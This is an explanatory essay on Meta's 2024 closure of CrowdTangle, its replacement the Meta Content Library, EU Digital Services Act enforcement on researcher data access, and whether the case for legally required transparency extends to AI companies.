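# Meta's closure of CrowdTangle and the case for legally required AI transparency

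## What was CrowdTangle, and why did Meta close it?

CrowdTangle was a web tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were getting likes, comments and shares. Facebook, now Meta, bought it in 2016 and let journalists, researchers, election officials and campaign groups use it for free. For many of them, it became the main way to see what was spreading on the two platforms. Meta closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election, and replaced it with the Meta Content Library, a more restricted product for approved academic and non-profit researchers. Advocates of transparency laws now cite the closure as evidence that outside scrutiny of technology companies, including AI companies, should not depend on the companies' consent.

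### What the tool did and who used it

CrowdTangle covered only public content. A user typically began with a list of accounts, such as the pages of every candidate in an election or accounts known for spreading hoaxes. CrowdTangle then showed, in close to real time, what those accounts were posting and how people were reacting. Users could also search posts by keyword, follow the growth of an account or a group of accounts over months, and download historical data. Those who could program could use the API (application programming interface), which let their programs request data directly from the company's systems, to collect posts in bulk and analyse them in other software.

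CrowdTangle had a wide range of users. Silverman (2022), in *Testimony of Brandon Silverman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that CrowdTangle, which he co-founded, had worked with hundreds of local news outlets, with fact-checkers around the world and with human rights groups in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Sri Lanka. Election officials in all 50 US states had access in 2020, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Open Letter To Meta* (2024). Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* put the total number of users in the tens of thousands.

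Some of what they found led to action. Shiffman and Silverman (2025), in *The Case for Transparency*, collected examples, three of which give a fair idea of the work:

- In April 2020 the Stanford Internet Observatory studied 18 Facebook pages that promoted Saif Gaddafi, son of the former Libyan ruler. The pages often published identical messages at the same moment, and some claimed that the CIA had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Facebook removed them.
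- In July 2020 Daniel Funke, a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, kept CrowdTangle lists of habitual spreaders of false claims. Alerts from those lists began to fill with the name of the furniture retailer Wayfair. He searched further and traced a conspiracy theory about child trafficking, which he then debunked.
- In June 2024 ABC News in Australia found five Facebook pages, run from Nigeria, that mixed Russian talking points with support for the Reform UK party before the British election. Meta shut them down on 1 July, six weeks before it shut down CrowdTangle.

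Silverman has an interest in the tool's reputation, and he and Shiffman concede that it is hard to link a particular investigation to a particular outcome. The British case also drew on Facebook's separate ad library. But Funke's work on the Wayfair story did depend on the tool, since he learned of the story from one of its alerts.

### Engagement and reach

CrowdTangle measured engagement, meaning the likes, comments, shares and other reactions that a post receives. It did not measure reach, meaning how many people saw the post. The two can come apart completely. Here is an invented example with three posts:

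| Post (invented figures) | Reach | Engagement | Reactions per 100 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan commentary | 200,000 | 30,000 | 15 |
| Local news report | 800,000 | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| Recipe video | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

The commentary ranks first by engagement and the recipe last, but ranking by reach reverses the order. Engagement equals reach multiplied by the average number of reactions per viewer, so a post that provokes a small audience can get more engagement than one that a huge audience scrolls past. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things, how much people reacted to a post and how many people saw it.

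This difference was central to a long dispute. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, set up an automated Twitter account that used CrowdTangle to list the ten link posts from US Facebook pages that had received the most engagement over the previous day. Right-wing commentators dominated the lists. Ben Shapiro, for example, held four of the ten places on the list for 13 July 2021, which Nieman Lab reproduced. Many journalists took such lists as proof that Facebook's algorithms favoured inflammatory politics. Facebook's executives replied that the lists were misleading because they should have measured reach, not engagement. Robyn Caplan of the research institute Data & Society pointed out, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook transparency report turns out to be anything but*, that Facebook had once promoted engagement as the most important metric.

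The executives' objection was valid but limited, and outsiders could not test it because only Facebook's staff could see reach, apart from view counts on videos. Nieman Lab, drawing on Roose's reporting, recounted that executives checked his lists and found them accurate. Some then proposed adding reach data to CrowdTangle, hoping reporters would cite it instead. Silverman replied that his team had already tried ranking stories by reach, and that false and misleading ones rose to the top of that list too.

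In 2021, Facebook published its own first Widely Viewed Content Report, which ranked domains, links, pages and posts by how many people had seen them. Political content was largely absent from the rankings. The most-viewed link, with 87.2 million views, belonged to an obscure site that charged fans to meet former Green Bay Packers football players, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing*.

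The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked the report's accuracy using a panel of Facebook users who shared the contents of their feeds. *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) applied Facebook's method to the panel and obtained a similar top 20. But that method counts each user once per domain, so a person who saw one link to a site counts as much as a person who saw fifty. The companion article, *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021), pointed out that every way of measuring popularity gives a different picture. In an earlier Nieman Lab survey of 173 people's feeds, mainstream publishers led the list of what people saw, with some partisan outlets among them. The sample was far too small to be conclusive, as the survey's author admitted.

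Silverman never accepted the strongest reading of Roose's lists. In *Brandon Silverman, ex-Crowdtangle/Facebook* (2022), an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, he called them one metric and said that Facebook was not a right-wing echo chamber. He argued that American conservatives are a more uniform audience and concentrate on a few overtly partisan voices, while people on the left divide their attention between partisan pages and the mainstream press. A top-ten list will favour the more concentrated audience even if the algorithm treats both alike. The lists therefore showed that right-wing pages drew the most reactions among link posts, but neither they nor a ranking by reach could have shown why.

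### From purchase to closure

Silverman and Matt Garmur created CrowdTangle in 2011, according to Kerr (2024) in *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*, though Tech Policy Press' *Independent Researchers and Journalists Mourn the Loss of CrowdTangle* gives 2012. They first meant it to help community organisers gather the Facebook activity around a cause in one place. Around 2012 and 2013, Facebook began to put far more news into its users' feeds. Publishers' traffic rose sharply, and CrowdTangle turned to serving newsrooms, which wanted to know which stories were becoming popular. Facebook bought the company in November 2016, and from 2018 the team took on the broader mission of making the platform transparent to outsiders, including academics.

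Facebook began breaking up the CrowdTangle team in spring 2021, and more than 50 people moved to other projects or left. Silverman gave the Senate three different dates. He wrote that Facebook disbanded the team in spring 2020 and that he left shortly afterwards, but later in the same document he placed the collapse in May 2021 and the decisive internal debate in October 2021. The first date cannot be right, and is most likely a slip for spring 2021, because the team was still preparing a hub for the November 2020 election and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Brandon Silverman* dates his departure to October 2021. Truth or Fiction, drawing on Roose's column, says CrowdTangle's employees were transferred to Facebook's "integrity" department in April 2021, and by that July Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* was reporting that the company was splitting up the team.

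After that, the tool deteriorated. Facebook stopped accepting new users in January 2022, and those who still had access complained of bugs and breakdowns, as AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* reported later that year. The article says that in February 2022 the company reportedly began a formal process to shut CrowdTangle down, then held off while the EU negotiated its Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest platforms to give researchers data.

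In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the wider release of CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library. *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (Clegg, 2023) presented the library as the most comprehensive research tool the company had built. On 14 March 2024 Meta told CrowdTangle's users that it would close in five months.

Appeals to keep CrowdTangle open began at once. About 50 countries were to hold elections that year, and the signatories of the Mozilla Foundation letter asked Meta to keep the tool running until January 2025. On 7 May, a second coalition asked Meta to keep it until at least 31 January 2025, so that monitoring would cover the US vote and the inauguration (Human Rights Watch, *Letter Urging Meta Maintain CrowdTangle Tool Through Upcoming Elections*, 2024). The European Commission had already objected when it opened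 an investigation of Meta under the DSA. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed users in May, and 32 of 36 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. The sample was small, and the respondents probably cared more about the closure than most users did.

Members of Congress from both parties joined in on 24 July with a letter led by Senators Coons, a Democrat, and Cassidy, a Republican (Coons and Cassidy, 2024). They asked for a delay of at least six months and praised Meta for having offered the tool when many competitors offered nothing comparable. On 13 August Lofgren (2024), a Democratic member of the House, warned that the closure might severely disrupt research already under way. By then, Kerr reported, more than 50,000 people had signed letters and petitions. Meta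 replied to the lawmakers by describing the new library's features and saying that the notice period was there to let people finish their projects. CrowdTangle closed on 14 August, the date Meta had set in March.

### Meta's reasons and the critics' explanation

Meta offered three reasons. CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture; regulation had changed; and the new library met the company's standards of privacy and security.

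The first reason has some merit, since CrowdTangle lacked reach data and the Meta Content Library includes view counts. On the day of the announcement, a Meta spokesperson told Nieman Lab (*A window into Facebook closes*, 2024) that relying on the tool for research into misinformation "may have caused confusion". Clegg went further and said that CrowdTangle had been built for a wholly different purpose. That was true, but it was misleading about how the tool was later used. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook's own employees had trained academics to use it. In any case, the lack of reach data was a reason to add it, which Silverman's team had already tried to do.

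Meta gave the regulatory reason in its closure FAQ, saying that ending CrowdTangle would let it "focus resources" on tools built to meet new data-sharing requirements. The timing fits, since Nieman Lab too reported that Meta kept CrowdTangle online until it felt able to satisfy the DSA. But the new law explains only why Meta built the library, not why it had to close the older tool. The Mozilla Foundation letter's signatories argued that Meta could run both without risking a breach of the rules. They called the closure a matter of resource allocation, which is close to what Meta's wording implies.

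There is little public evidence that privacy or security concerns led Meta to close CrowdTangle. In the interview reported in Axios' *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (2024), Clegg recalled a long pullback after Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. That history gives Meta reason to prefer a system that vets applicants and keeps much of the data in a closed environment. But neither the FAQ nor the notice that replaced the tool, Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024), mentions any breach or abuse of CrowdTangle data, and the tool covered only posts that were already public.

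Critics say Meta closed CrowdTangle because the tool's findings embarrassed the company. Their best evidence comes from insiders. Brian Boland, the vice-president who oversaw CrowdTangle, left Facebook in 2020 and told Roose that executives had liked the tool's transparency until it produced press coverage they disliked. Silverman testified that the internal debate in 2021 was about whether transparency was worth the scrutiny it brought. Facebook denied this at the time. A spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Axios that the reorganisation was meant to integrate CrowdTangle better into the team working on transparency. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the next three years, when CrowdTangle took no new users and received hardly any maintenance.

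All of this testimony, however, concerns 2020 and 2021. It is strong evidence of why Facebook broke up the team, but weaker evidence of why Meta switched the tool off in 2024, long after both men had left. In March 2024 Silverman himself told Scire (2024), in *CrowdTangle co-founder Brandon Silverman says it's time to force companies to share*, that people made too much of Roose's tweets and that Facebook was "moving out of news entirely". Axios likewise described the closure as part of Meta's turn from news and politics towards viral video. If that is right, Meta closed a tool for publishers because it no longer wanted their business, and the end of the bad headlines was at most a welcome side effect.

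These explanations are compatible. Most likely, CrowdTangle lost its staff and defenders because it embarrassed Meta, the company's retreat from news removed the commercial reason to revive it, and the DSA affected when Meta could drop it. Only Meta knows how much each factor counted in the 2024 decision and what the old tool would have cost to maintain.

Silverman thought the larger problem was incentives. CrowdTangle was an example of voluntary transparency, in which a company chooses to grant access and can withdraw it. He told the senators that YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and Snapchat disclosed almost nothing and so avoided most of the criticism that Facebook drew by sharing its data. Colleagues inside the company noticed and asked why they shouldn't do the same. His argument holds whatever Meta's motive was in 2024, because Meta didn't need anyone's permission to close CrowdTangle. After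 failing to persuade Meta by letter to keep the tool open for another six months, Senators Coons and Cassidy urged the Senate to take up their Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Coons's office explained that the act would require major platforms to make a tool like CrowdTangle widely available.

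## Did a legal duty give researchers something better?

By late 2026, an approved researcher could see more kinds of Facebook and Instagram content than CrowdTangle had shown, including comments and view counts. But Meta admitted fewer kinds of people to the new tool and let them export less data. The EU's DSA probably kept Meta from ending researchers' access altogether, but it has not yet made Meta provide anything as open as CrowdTangle. The European Commission has not decided whether the access Meta provides is enough.

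### Who may use the Meta Content Library

Under the rules Meta published in April 2026, applicants to the Meta Content Library must belong to a university or another not-for-profit body that has scientific or public-interest research as a primary purpose or core activity. Meta leaves the review of applications to the Secure Data Access Center (CASD), a French organisation that manages access to confidential data.

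These rules leave out commercial newsrooms. Kevin Roose, for instance, could not get access as a columnist for *The New York Times*. A non-profit newsroom might argue that research is one of its core activities, but The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, itself a non-profit newsroom, called the library "virtually useless to journalists" in *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024), published on the day of the closure.

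### What the library covers

Meta has widened the library's coverage several times, so any figure for it needs a date. The library includes Instagram business and creator accounts of any size. Unverified personal accounts need a minimum number of followers, and Meta has cut that minimum three times since January 2024, according to its changelog for the tool.

The minimum's effect depends on who posts the content that users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured this with two automated accounts posing as users, one on Instagram and one on TikTok. The accounts interacted mainly with political posts, and the researchers recorded everything the platforms sent to the browser. The Instagram account browsed the Explore feed, which recommends public posts from strangers, from 16 July to 6 November 2024, during the US election campaign. The TikTok account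 ran during the German campaign of early 2025. The researchers compared the more than 4,000 posts they collected with what the platforms' research tools made available.

| Minimum in force from | Followers needed (personal Instagram accounts) | Share of posts in the test feed from accounts below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2024 | 50,000 | not calculated |
| 18 April 2024 | 25,000 | 49.35% |
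| 11 November 2024 | 1,000 | 11.45% |
| 10 November 2025 | 100 | 2.47% |

The paper's headline figure, that the research tools leave out up to about half of what users see, applies to Instagram under the old minimum of 25,000 followers. Under the current minimum, the tools leave out about 2.5%. Even for 2024, half may be too high, because the calculation sorts posts by follower count alone, while Meta's minimum applied only to personal accounts. The figure also comes from a single account with a political feed. But the 25,000 minimum was in force when CrowdTangle closed, and Meta lowered it six days after the US presidential election.

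Researchers also get less information about each post than the user's browser does. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields sent to the browser, 100 available through the library's API and 14 in its web interface. Many of the 236 are surely of no interest outside Meta, but some of the missing ones appear, from their names, to record whether Instagram had attached a warning to the post, had it fact-checked or limited its spread. Meta does not document these fields. If that reading is right, the library withholds much of what a researcher would need to study how Meta handles misinformation.

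The library also doesn't keep posts that users delete or Meta removes. Meta sends researchers lists of these posts and requires them to delete their own copies. Bekavac and Mayer measured how quickly posts disappear, but only on TikTok. At their last check, in March 2025, 54% of the political posts they had collected were still online, compared with 79% of the others. The rate for political posts may be different on Instagram, but any study of moderation that relies on surviving posts will miss most of what it set out to study.

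CrowdTangle also had gaps. For *Seeing like an API*, Cullen, Ellison and Pasquetto (2026) interviewed 20 academics who had used its API. The interviewees complained that CrowdTangle left out accounts with too few followers, contained no comments and dropped posts without explanation. They coped by getting as much as they could out of the API, adding data from other sources and checking its results against outside evidence. They were still unsure how complete the data was, which limited the questions they could ask and how much they could trust the answers. The study covers only academics and does not compare CrowdTangle with its replacement, but its findings suggest that some of the people who mourned CrowdTangle in 2024 overrated it.

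The library fixes some of these faults. It includes comments and can search for text inside images. It also covers Threads and public WhatsApp channels. Its most important addition is the view count, which CrowdTangle offered only for videos. Meta's *Data dictionary* defines a view as an appearance of the post on someone's screen. On Facebook, the post must be fully visible or fill at least half the screen's height for a quarter of a second. Views count appearances rather than people, so they are not quite the same as reach, and Meta gives no figure for posts with fewer than 100 views or from before 2017. But since November 2024 the API has ranked search results by views by default, so an approved researcher can produce roughly the ranking that Facebook's executives said Roose should have used.

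### Taking the data out

CrowdTangle's users could download posts in bulk, which the Meta Content Library allows only in part. Its web interface exports posts from larger accounts as spreadsheets. In April 2026, Meta's overview page listed the minimum as 15,000 followers or likes for Facebook pages and 25,000 followers for Facebook profiles and all Instagram accounts. Verified profiles and accounts were exempt. Bekavac and Mayer's figure of about half is out of date as a measure of what researchers can see, but under those limits it was still a fair guess at how much of such a feed they could not download. In July 2026, the *Data dictionary* listed a minimum of 100 followers for profiles and Instagram accounts. Either Meta lowered the minimum in between or its documents disagree.

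For large studies researchers need the API, and Meta forbids them to download Facebook or Instagram data from it by any means. They must work inside a "clean room", a closed computing environment that holds the data and lets only summary results out. Bruns and Vodden, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology who described the system in 2026, found that Meta had made it much easier to use since the first version, which required logging in to one virtual computer and from there to another. But they listed several kinds of research that it still rules out or makes very hard:

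- Anyone who cannot program in Python or R is shut out, which affects media and communication scholars in particular.
- Researchers usually cannot take a sample of posts out, classify them by hand and bring the results back in.
- They cannot combine the data with data from another platform's clean room, so a study that follows a rumour from Facebook to TikTok can compare only totals.
- Meta's own clean room deletes all retrieved data from the working directory on the first of each month, which hampers any study that runs for longer.

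The API also limits researchers to 1,000 queries and 500,000 comments in any seven days, according to Bekavac and Mayer. The ten most commented posts in their data had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each, so collecting the comments on a single post could use up the allowance for weeks.

The clean room has a real purpose, because once a dataset is on a researcher's laptop, a platform can't enforce the deletion of a post that its writer regrets or stop the data from being passed on. Bruns and Vodden accept the concern but say that harm from data sharing among academics has been extremely rare. They add that historians and election researchers sometimes need posts that politicians or propagandists have deleted. Meta's caution is easy to defend for posts by ordinary people with 100 followers, but much harder to defend for the pages of parties and governments.

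### What Article 40 requires

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data. One, Article 40(12), covers public data. It requires the largest platforms to give researchers access to whatever is publicly accessible on their services, in real time where technically possible. The researchers need not work at a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests and use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights. Researchers apply to the platform, which runs its own procedure. The law does not define "publicly accessible" in detail, so Meta set its own follower minimums.

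Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, which CrowdTangle never offered. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for Meta is the Irish one. If the regulator is satisfied that the project meets the law's conditions, it gives the researcher "vetted" status and instructs the platform to provide the data. Records of what a recommendation system showed, and to whom, could help to settle whether Facebook's algorithm favoured partisan pages, a question that neither engagement nor reach could answer. The detailed rules came into force only on 29 October 2025, so it is too early to say how much of this data researchers will get.

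A platform that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission enforces the rules against the largest platforms, and its cases have been slow.

### Enforcement against Meta and X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024, weeks before the European Parliament elections and while CrowdTangle was still running. Among other things, it objected that Meta was withdrawing a tool for monitoring elections in real time without an adequate replacement. Meta put up public displays of election content on CrowdTangle. The Mozilla Foundation's *Don't be fooled by Meta's transparency display* reported that searches for one country brought up candidates from another and that the location filters made foreign interference harder to monitor. It added that the Meta Content Library could not produce public dashboards. Meta closed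 CrowdTangle that August despite the proceedings.

On 24 October 2025, eighteen months after opening the case, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Bekavac and Mayer, the Commission objected to burdensome procedures and to tools that leave researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. The Commission also criticised how Facebook and Instagram let users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. These findings are provisional, and the companies may reply before any final decision.

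Meta has settled only the part of the case about reporting and appeals. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's promises on these legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers. Three days later the Commission added preliminary findings on scam advertisements to the same proceedings, which it had opened in April 2024, as reported in its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Researcher access appears to remain unresolved, since the Commission has announced neither a decision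 nor a settlement on it more than 13 months after its preliminary finding on that issue and more than two years after CrowdTangle closed.

The case against X, formerly Twitter, has gone further. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Access for researchers was one of the grounds, alongside X's paid "verified" badges and its archive of advertisements. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission accepted measures X proposed to remedy infringements behind the fine. But X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support it, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission says it is ready to defend the fine. If X wins, the Commission's position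 against Meta will probably weaken too.

### What difference the law made

One objection to using CrowdTangle as an argument for legal mandates is that a mandate may have helped to close it. The Social Media Lab noted that Meta cited new regulatory requirements when it announced the closure. Perhaps Meta learned from the DSA how little it had to provide, and then dropped everything beyond that.

Meta reportedly began to shut CrowdTangle down in February 2022 but held off while the EU negotiated the DSA. If that report is right, the prospect of the law delayed the closure by about two years rather than hastening it. The law may still have made it easier for Meta to close the tool in 2024, since by then Meta had a substitute product to offer regulators.

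The easiest claim to support is that the law preserved some access. In 2023, before the DSA's duties for the largest platforms began that August, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its academic API (Mimizuka, Brown, Yang and colleagues, *Post-Post-API Age*, 2025). Researchers who wanted as much data as before then faced a price of $42,500 a month, according to NetLab UFRJ's *The Data Transparency Crisis*. Meta closed CrowdTangle a year after the duties began and replaced it with a free tool. Two companies are a small sample, and Elon Musk's Twitter was an unusual one, but without the DSA Meta would have had little reason to replace a tool it had neglected for three years.

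It is harder to say whether the law improved access. *Data Not Found*, a study led by Leal and Santini, compared 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil. NetLab, a research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and the University of Cambridge did the work, mostly between October and December 2025. They scored each platform out of 100 on access to users' posts and, separately, on access to advertising data. For posts, they rated Facebook and Instagram "Negligible" (1 to 20 points) in all three places, although only the EU has a law like Article 40. YouTube and Bluesky earned the top rating, "Meaningful", everywhere. For advertising data, Meta was rated "Meaningful" in the UK, "Limited" in the EU and "Deficient" in Brazil. NetLab attributed the good British result to features that Meta had built for the EU and then extended to the UK.

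Meta offers the same library in all three places, so its equal scores for posts don't show whether the DSA achieved anything. If Meta built the library because of the DSA, Brazilian researchers benefit from the European law too, and a comparison between regions cannot detect the effect. The rating is also harsh, because it is based on Meta's ban on exporting data from the API and gives little weight to the library's comments and view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked.

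Meta widened coverage on 10 November 2025 by lowering the follower minimum from 1,000 to 100, 17 days after the Commission's preliminary findings. It may have planned the change long before, and it had made a larger cut a year earlier. But the Commission's case was open at the time of both cuts, and the Commission can impose a fine of 6% of turnover, so regulatory pressure is at least a plausible reason for them.

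The DSA seems to have influenced who can use the tool. Article 40(12) covers researchers who are independent of commercial interests, and Meta admits universities and non-profit bodies. Both criteria exclude the commercial newsrooms that relied on CrowdTangle, and Meta had no legal reason to give their reporters access.

The law explains much less about the limits on export, which Meta chose. Article 40(12) does not require a clean room for public posts, monthly deletion of files or a ban on downloads from the API, and YouTube, which is subject to the same article, offers an API without a clean room. The Commission provisionally believes that Meta gives less access than the DSA requires. If it confirms that view, Meta will have to open the library further or pay a fine.

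## Does the same reasoning apply to AI companies?

The reasoning applies well to usage data, meaning records of what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer, because the companies hold nearly all of it. It applies less well to how the systems behave, because anyone with an account can question a chatbot and write down the replies. Set out in premises, the argument from CrowdTangle to AI is this:

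1. Whoever grants access can withdraw it.
2. Findings that embarrass a company give it a reason to do so.
3. Outsiders cannot replace what they lose.
4. AI companies are in the same position as Meta.
5. So access to AI companies' data and systems should rest on law.

The fourth premise is true only as far as the first three hold for AI companies, so each of those three needs checking against what AI companies have done.

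### Who makes the argument

Few writers make the whole argument, and even fewer mention CrowdTangle. Metaxa and Engler (2026) come close in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that two decades of social media research have shown that researchers cannot count on technology companies for data, and that AI companies face many of the same incentives. But they draw this lesson from social media in general and do not mention CrowdTangle.

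Two academic papers mention CrowdTangle's closure. One of them, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025), lists it among the ways companies obstruct independent research. The paper treats social media, search engines and AI as one industry, but nearly all its evidence comes from social media. Its main AI example is Timnit Gebru, a researcher who it says lost her job at Google after refusing to retract work on problems with large language models. Google said she had resigned. The paper gives reasons to expect AI companies to behave like Meta, but little evidence that they already do.

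In the other paper, *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), Burnat and Davidson write mostly about the AI systems that rank and moderate posts on social platforms, and say little about chatbots. They pair eight launches of AI features between 2018 and 2024 with data restrictions at the same platform, always less than six months apart, and infer that platforms restrict data more as they rely more on AI. This is weak evidence, because platforms launch AI features so often that almost any restriction will fall within six months of one. Burnat and Davidson also date the announcement of CrowdTangle's closure to 2023, though Meta made it in March 2024, and count Twitter's 2021 academic programme as a restriction, though it gave researchers more data. They are more convincing when they point out that platforms share more data with commercial partners than with researchers, which makes it hard to believe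 that privacy is the main reason platforms refuse researchers.

### Have AI companies withdrawn anything?

The first premise is nearly true by definition of anything a company gives voluntarily. The best record of what AI companies disclose, and have stopped disclosing, is an annual index of the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about the making, properties and use of their main model. The researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13.

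The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall is not like for like, because the researchers rewrote the questions and added new companies, including xAI. But most companies that they had also scored in 2024 did worse as well:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
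| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

New questions could easily explain a drop of two or six points, but they are less likely to explain one of 29 or 37. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, is the clearest case of withdrawal. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not.

The wide range of scores is a problem for the fourth premise, since companies in the same position should behave more alike. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may well insist on documentation that the public never asks for. The makers of the best-known chatbots look more like Meta. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but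 gain little from a high one. Silverman made a similar complaint about the incentives of social media companies.

Researchers need access to AI models as well as disclosure, and that access also depends on the companies' permission. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers whose models were available only through their own services. Researchers could send questions to the models and, in many cases, train them further. They often could not examine the filters around a model or the version that existed before the company tuned it for the public, and the leading developers did not share their training data. A company could also suspend the account of a researcher who tested its model for dangerous behaviour, and few companies had an adequate appeals process. Some of these findings are out of date, but a company that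 runs its model on its own servers still decides who may use it.

Models with published weights are an exception. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a company has released them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The company can decline to publish its next model, but it cannot take back the copies. By contrast, Meta could end all use of CrowdTangle in a day because the tool ran on Meta's servers. Open weights do not solve the problem of usage data, though. Nicholas (2024) points out in *Grounding AI Policy* that there may be no central body that can see how people use an open model, so the data may not exist in one place.

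### Do AI companies hide embarrassing findings?

The evidence for the second premise is thinner for AI than for Meta, where insiders described the debate over CrowdTangle. But AI companies' usage reports do show how much a company can leave out. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT covered only consumer accounts, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. It left out business and education customers, people who were not logged in, users under 18, anyone who had opted out of training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Most of these exclusions have decent reasons, such as protecting children's privacy, but they mean the study doesn't show how minors use ChatGPT or what banned users were doing with it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent reports by two AI companies never mention erotic or pornographic content.

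In *I read the AI usage reports*, David compared studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concluded that they agree far more than they differ. He discloses that he helped write OpenAI's study. Agreement between competitors makes it less likely that any of them distorted its main figures, but it provides no information about any subject that all three leave out.

The best evidence on the other side is that Anthropic has let outsiders study its usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with three groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about Claude's users. Claude answered the questions for about 250,000 conversations, and the group received categories and percentages but never saw the conversations. The contracts let the groups publish results that were inconvenient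 for Anthropic. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

Anthropic itself disclosed most of the pilot's limits. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the company picked groups it already knew and trusted, left out its business customers and paid for the analysis. It also made the final decision on which results to hand over. In each study it removed or edited categories that covered roughly 3% to 4% of the conversations, mainly because they described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. That seems a sensible precaution, but the researchers had to trust Anthropic's explanation for the changes.

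The ban on reading conversations also made mistakes hard to catch. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's data, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question for this reason.

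Bak-Coleman and colleagues call such arrangements "independence by permission", quoting the observer who oversaw a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design. During the study it introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published papers did not initially disclose. Anthropic's terms look better than Meta's, since the company says it did not steer proposals according to how the findings would reflect on it. But Anthropic runs the programme by choice and has not yet decided whether it can expand it.

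Anthropic released most of what the pilot revealed about misuse of Claude, so at least one AI company does not suppress everything unflattering. But the second premise is only that embarrassing findings give a company a reason to withdraw access, and a company can have that reason for years before acting on it. Facebook owned CrowdTangle for more than four years before it broke up the team. Anthropic's pilot ran for a few months and has not yet produced a finding that seriously damages the company, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if one appeared.

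### What can outsiders replace?

Chatbots and social media differ most on the third premise. CrowdTangle made public posts easier to find and count, but the posts themselves stayed on Facebook and Instagram after it closed. Chats were never public. On the other hand, a researcher can create new evidence about a chatbot simply by using it:

| | Public social media posts | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
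| Who can see them? | Anyone, while they stay online | The user and the company |
| Do people see the same thing? | Yes, though each person's feed selects different posts | No, answers vary between users and between attempts |
| Can outsiders create new evidence? | Only to a limited extent, since they mostly watch what others post | Yes, by asking questions |
| Can outsiders study the past? | Partly, from posts that remain | Only from saved records, or by running an old model with published weights |

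Researchers who lose access to posts can try scraping, or collecting pages automatically without the platform's help. This is laborious and sometimes risky. Elon Musk's X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech. Researchers can't scrape private chats with AI systems, so without the company's help they have to rely on users who agree to share theirs.

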